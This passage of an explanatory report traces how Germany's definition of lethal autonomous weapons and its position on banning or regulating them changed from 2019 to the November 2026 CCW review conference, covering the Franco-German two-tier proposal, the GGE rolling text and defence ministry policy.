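### The old definition in 2019 and 2020

The change took time. In March 2019, the Foreign Office again presented autonomy as the ability to evaluate a situation without pre-defined goals. In November 2019, Altmann still treated the defence ministry's 2014 draft as current.

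In a 2020 reply to a question from the Left party, the government wrote that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and in particular the use of lethal force. This position did not rely on the machine's abilities. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, quotes the reply as the government's clear position at the time. Germany had already referred to human control alongside its definition in 2018. Later German texts kept the references to human control but dropped most of the definition.

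Germany had good reasons to drop its definition. SWP (2021) argued that states cannot regulate LAWS as a category of weapon, the way they can regulate cluster munitions, because very different platforms can have autonomous functions and those functions can be spread across several connected machines. The underlying technology is not a good basis for a ban either, since it will change and terms such as "artificial intelligence" are vague. SWP suggested using the ICRC's functional definition instead.

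### The French definition of 2021

In 2021 France presented a definition of its own to the Geneva talks, and Germany supported it. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for SWP, describe its two categories:

- Fully autonomous lethal weapon systems can select a target and start an attack without human intervention, and can also modify their strategic mission. France and Germany wanted to ban them.
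- Partially autonomous systems select and attack targets within a framework that human operators have set, but cannot make more far-reaching decisions. France and Germany wanted to regulate them.

This was a real change from 2018. Brimstone in its search mode, the Korean sentry gun when it fires by itself and a ship's automatic missile defence are all partially autonomous in the French sense, but the German definition left them out. By supporting France, Germany accepted that states needed rules for such weapons even though the weapons could not learn.

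The condition for a ban was still hard to meet. A machine that modifies its strategic mission is close to the machine in the 2018 statement that can "re-define" its goals. The French threshold is higher in that it leaves out machines that keep their goals and only develop new strategies, which Germany had also counted, but it is much lower in that France did not require self-awareness.

China used almost the same property to define which weapons the treaty would cover. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, it wanted to count a weapon as autonomous only if the weapon could modify or expand its strategic mission by itself. The treaty would not apply to any other weapons, whereas the Franco-German proposal would exempt them from the ban but still regulate them.

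Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues criticised France and Germany for still speaking only of "lethal" systems. They wrote that non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish clearly from lethal ones.

### The coalition agreement of 2021

In November 2021 the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats agreed to govern together. They rejected "lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control" and promised to work actively for the weapons' international "rejection", as translated in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* (Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch, 2021). Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues translate the word "rejection" as "outlawing" instead, so it was again unclear whether German politicians meant a treaty.

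The sentence has no condition about learning or self-awareness, but it keeps the word "completely" from Germany's 2018 pledge. Such pledges had a long history in German politics by then. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, an essay from about 2022, Sauer noted that the last three coalition agreements had all rejected weapons outside human control, each in a few sentences at most.

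Campaigners had offered the parties a different text, with a binding ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and can select and attack people, and binding rules for other weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The coalition's sentence did not commit the government to a treaty or to rules for weapons below its threshold. Küchenmeister and colleagues were disappointed because both the Greens' manifesto and a deputy leader of the Social Democrats had promised binding international law during the campaign.

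The government did not turn this sentence into a detailed policy. In July 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that Germany, unlike France, still had no national position on autonomous weapons. They suspected that the Foreign Office and the defence ministry disagreed, and said that Germany preferred to reach agreement with partners such as the United States and France before acting. That preference may also explain why Germany adopted a French definition instead of revising its own.

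### Two tiers

The proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest became known as the two-tier approach. It can avoid the air-defence problem, since a weapon can count as autonomous without being banned.

On May 15, 2023, Germany and the Philippines presented the idea to the GGE on behalf of 52 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023) said that all members of the group shared an approach with two parts, prohibitions and "measures and regulations". It asked delegates to look beneath "the labels of terminology" and did not define LAWS. It also did not specify which weapons to prohibit, which probably helped so many governments to sign.

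Germany was a little more specific in its own working paper of November 2024, in which it promised to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" under the CCW and towards regulations for weapons with autonomous functions. It also wanted any weapon to remain within a framework of human control during development, deployment and use. It set no condition about learning and did not limit the ban to weapons aimed at people.

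But Germany did not explain what it meant by "fully autonomous". If it had the French definition in mind, the ban would cover only weapons that can change their own mission. In ordinary English the phrase could also describe a simple sentry gun that nobody supervises. Germany did not mention its 2018 statement in the paper, so it neither repeated the old definition nor formally withdrew it.

In 2025 Germany and ten other European states, including France, Italy and the Netherlands, submitted a paper on the "human element", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The subject fits a wider shift. Sauer had written that serious discussions of regulation were now about which tasks a human must perform and which a machine may take over, and no longer about separating weapons by criteria such as lethality or the ability to learn.

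| Text | Learning or self-awareness required? | Only weapons aimed at people? | Human completely excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 statement | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 French definition (weapons to ban) | No, but the weapon can change its own mission | Only "lethal" weapons | No human intervention in selecting and attacking |
| 2021 coalition agreement | No | Only "lethal" weapons | Yes |
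| 2023 joint statement | No | No | No |
| 2024 working paper (weapons to ban) | No | No | "Fully autonomous", not defined |

### Did the narrow definition become a narrow ban?

One reading is that Germany kept its narrow idea but moved it from the definition of LAWS to the threshold for a ban, and accepted regulation for everything below that threshold.

The French definition fits this reading well. The German text of 2018 centred on a weapon that rewrites its own mission, and three years later that was the weapon France and Germany wanted to ban. The word "completely" in the coalition agreement also supports this reading.

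Germany changed its position only in part. In 2018 it used its narrow definition both to identify the weapons it rejected and to describe what autonomy is, and the text offered nothing specific for machines that didn't meet the definition. Germany later stopped using the definition to describe autonomy and proposed regulating the weapons that the definition had left out.

Germany also lowered the threshold when it stopped requiring self-awareness, which was the hardest condition to meet, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Although armies have an obvious reason not to want a weapon that can change its mission, such a weapon is easier to imagine than a conscious one.

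How much this change matters depends on which weapons would be banned, and other supporters of the two-tier approach would ban far more than Germany would. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by parliament's research staff, describes a version, based on texts from the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. This version would ban a sentry gun that follows fixed rules and shoots at soldiers without human approval. The Franco-German definition of 2021 would allow the gun, subject to regulation, because it cannot change its own mission.

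The drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut are a similar case. The ICRC's rule against targeting people would apply if the drones selected those soldiers on their own. A ban on weapons "completely" outside human control might not cover them, since a government could argue that the people who launched the swarm and set its task had kept some control. Altmann made the same objection to the German pledge in 2019.

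The ban's narrow scope would matter less if the regulations on partially autonomous weapons were strict, for example if they forbade using these weapons against people or in cities. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues urged the government in 2022 to work out such limits, but Germany's 2024 paper contains none.

### The rolling text

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons moved further from the 2018 definition in its rolling text of December 2025. Its members provisionally agreed that a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if a human set the target's parameters, and even if it can destroy objects or cause injury without killing anyone.

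As far as the definition goes, the clause on parameters removes most of the practical difference between the two French categories. Partially autonomous weapons count as LAWS, just as a machine that sets its own mission does. The clause on objects reverses Germany's old target condition, so the definition covers Harpy, which attacks radars.

The group argued about the word "identify". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair had put it back into the text after others had warned that it could narrow the scope. If a weapon must perform all three tasks, a government might exclude one that receives identified targets from another system. The chair added the clause on parameters to address this concern, but some observers at a consultation in January 2026 thought it inadequate. The text also allows certain types of systems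 to be excluded later.

The rolling text still mentions learning, but as something for states to control. They "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. France and Germany had wanted to ban weapons that change their mission. The rolling text treats such a weapon as a LAWS like any other and prohibits it only if it breaks a more general rule, for example because its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A weapon that chose its own new missions might well fail that test. The group did not include an explicit ban on weapons that target people, although some observers asked for one in January.

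In a November 2024 paper, Germany praised the work on an earlier version of the rolling text as an "excellent opportunity" to find a consensus, but did not comment on how the text characterised LAWS. Eckert reports that Germany later said in Geneva that a human does not need permanent direct control over a weapon. This position concerns how much control a treaty should require and would not change which weapons count as LAWS.

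In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the characterisation in the group's draft report "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. The group negotiated through the night and adopted its final report by consensus early on September 5. *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen, 2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the negotiators had weakened the definition in the last hours. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026) says the members also removed a reference to ethical standards and a requirement that a human check AI-generated targets, and blames mainly the United States and Russia.

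Germany joined the consensus on this report and so accepted a common description of LAWS for the purposes of the talks. A government can join a consensus on a text it finds acceptable even if it would prefer a different one.

### The defence ministry's own rules

For years Germany had no official document comparable to the Pentagon's directive. Sauer complained in about 2022 that there was still no up-to-date, binding German strategy for autonomy in weapons. A few papers from bodies under the ministry discussed the subject, including one from the army's development office, but they used definitions that were out of date in the scientific and diplomatic debate.

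By September 2026 the German defence ministry had published a policy document on artificial intelligence for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. In it, the ministry notes that there is no generally accepted definition of AI or even of intelligence. The ministry had once defined lethal autonomous weapons systems by their ability to reason, evaluate and learn.

Eckert also quotes the document's commitment to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of weapons, the same expression that the GGE uses. The ministry adds that human control is not the same as human interaction, so a weapon can now act without interaction and still be under control. In 2018, Germany had put the two together, requiring a LAWS to be independent of "human interaction or control".

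A ministry spokeswoman gave Eckert two examples. Once a human had released them, a ship's defences could fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. Weapons could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers. She said the decision to use force remained with a human, but did not say which steps of an attack a human must decide.

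Eckert concludes that the ministry now understands human control more broadly than before. The government's wording has certainly changed. In 2018 it denied that Germany had even semi-autonomous weapons, whereas the spokeswoman spoke of "semi-autonomous functions" as something the Bundeswehr might use. Practice may not have changed as much. Sauer, who wants strict regulation, also thought that a frigate's crew could control its automatic missile defence effectively without constant intervention, and pointed out that the Bundeswehr already used autonomy on its frigates.

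The suppressive fire is harder to reconcile with earlier German positions. Enemy positions normally have people in them, and Sauer had written that autonomous anti-personnel weapons were out of the question for the Bundeswehr. If a soldier designates the position and the machine only keeps firing, a human has selected the target. If the machine finds the positions itself, it both selects and attacks targets, so it would be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. In both cases the ministry could claim to have kept its 2018 pledge, because a human took part in the decision to use the weapon.

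In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, an article for a German law blog, Marxsen (2026) called for a more precise account of what human control means and urged Germany to press hard for international regulation.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, for their seventh review conference. They had to decide whether to follow the GGE's report with treaty negotiations. According to Rohrbach, more than 70 parties favoured binding rules, and the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had proposed drafting a new protocol by 2028.

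Germany, together with France, again argued for two tiers of rules. Citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (Fersen 2026) reports that the two governments wanted to ban only weapons operating "completely outside human control" and to regulate all others with autonomous functions. Eight years after the 2018 GGE session, the German position no longer included learning, self-awareness or human targets, but Germany still wanted a ban only where humans were completely excluded.

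Fersen objected that this does not cover the many cases in which a machine proposes and sorts the targets and sets the pace, while a soldier formally agrees. This is a fair objection to the ban, but in most such cases a human still approves each target, so the weapon would not be autonomous under the ICRC's definition either. The German threshold matters more for weapons that choose people as targets after a human has switched them on.

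In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate for negotiations. Germany did not sponsor the proposal, although it had promised in 2024 to keep working for a prohibition within the CCW.

taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) reported that the conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The parties instead agreed to further talks aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding, both for the weapons Germany wants to ban and for those it would only regulate.
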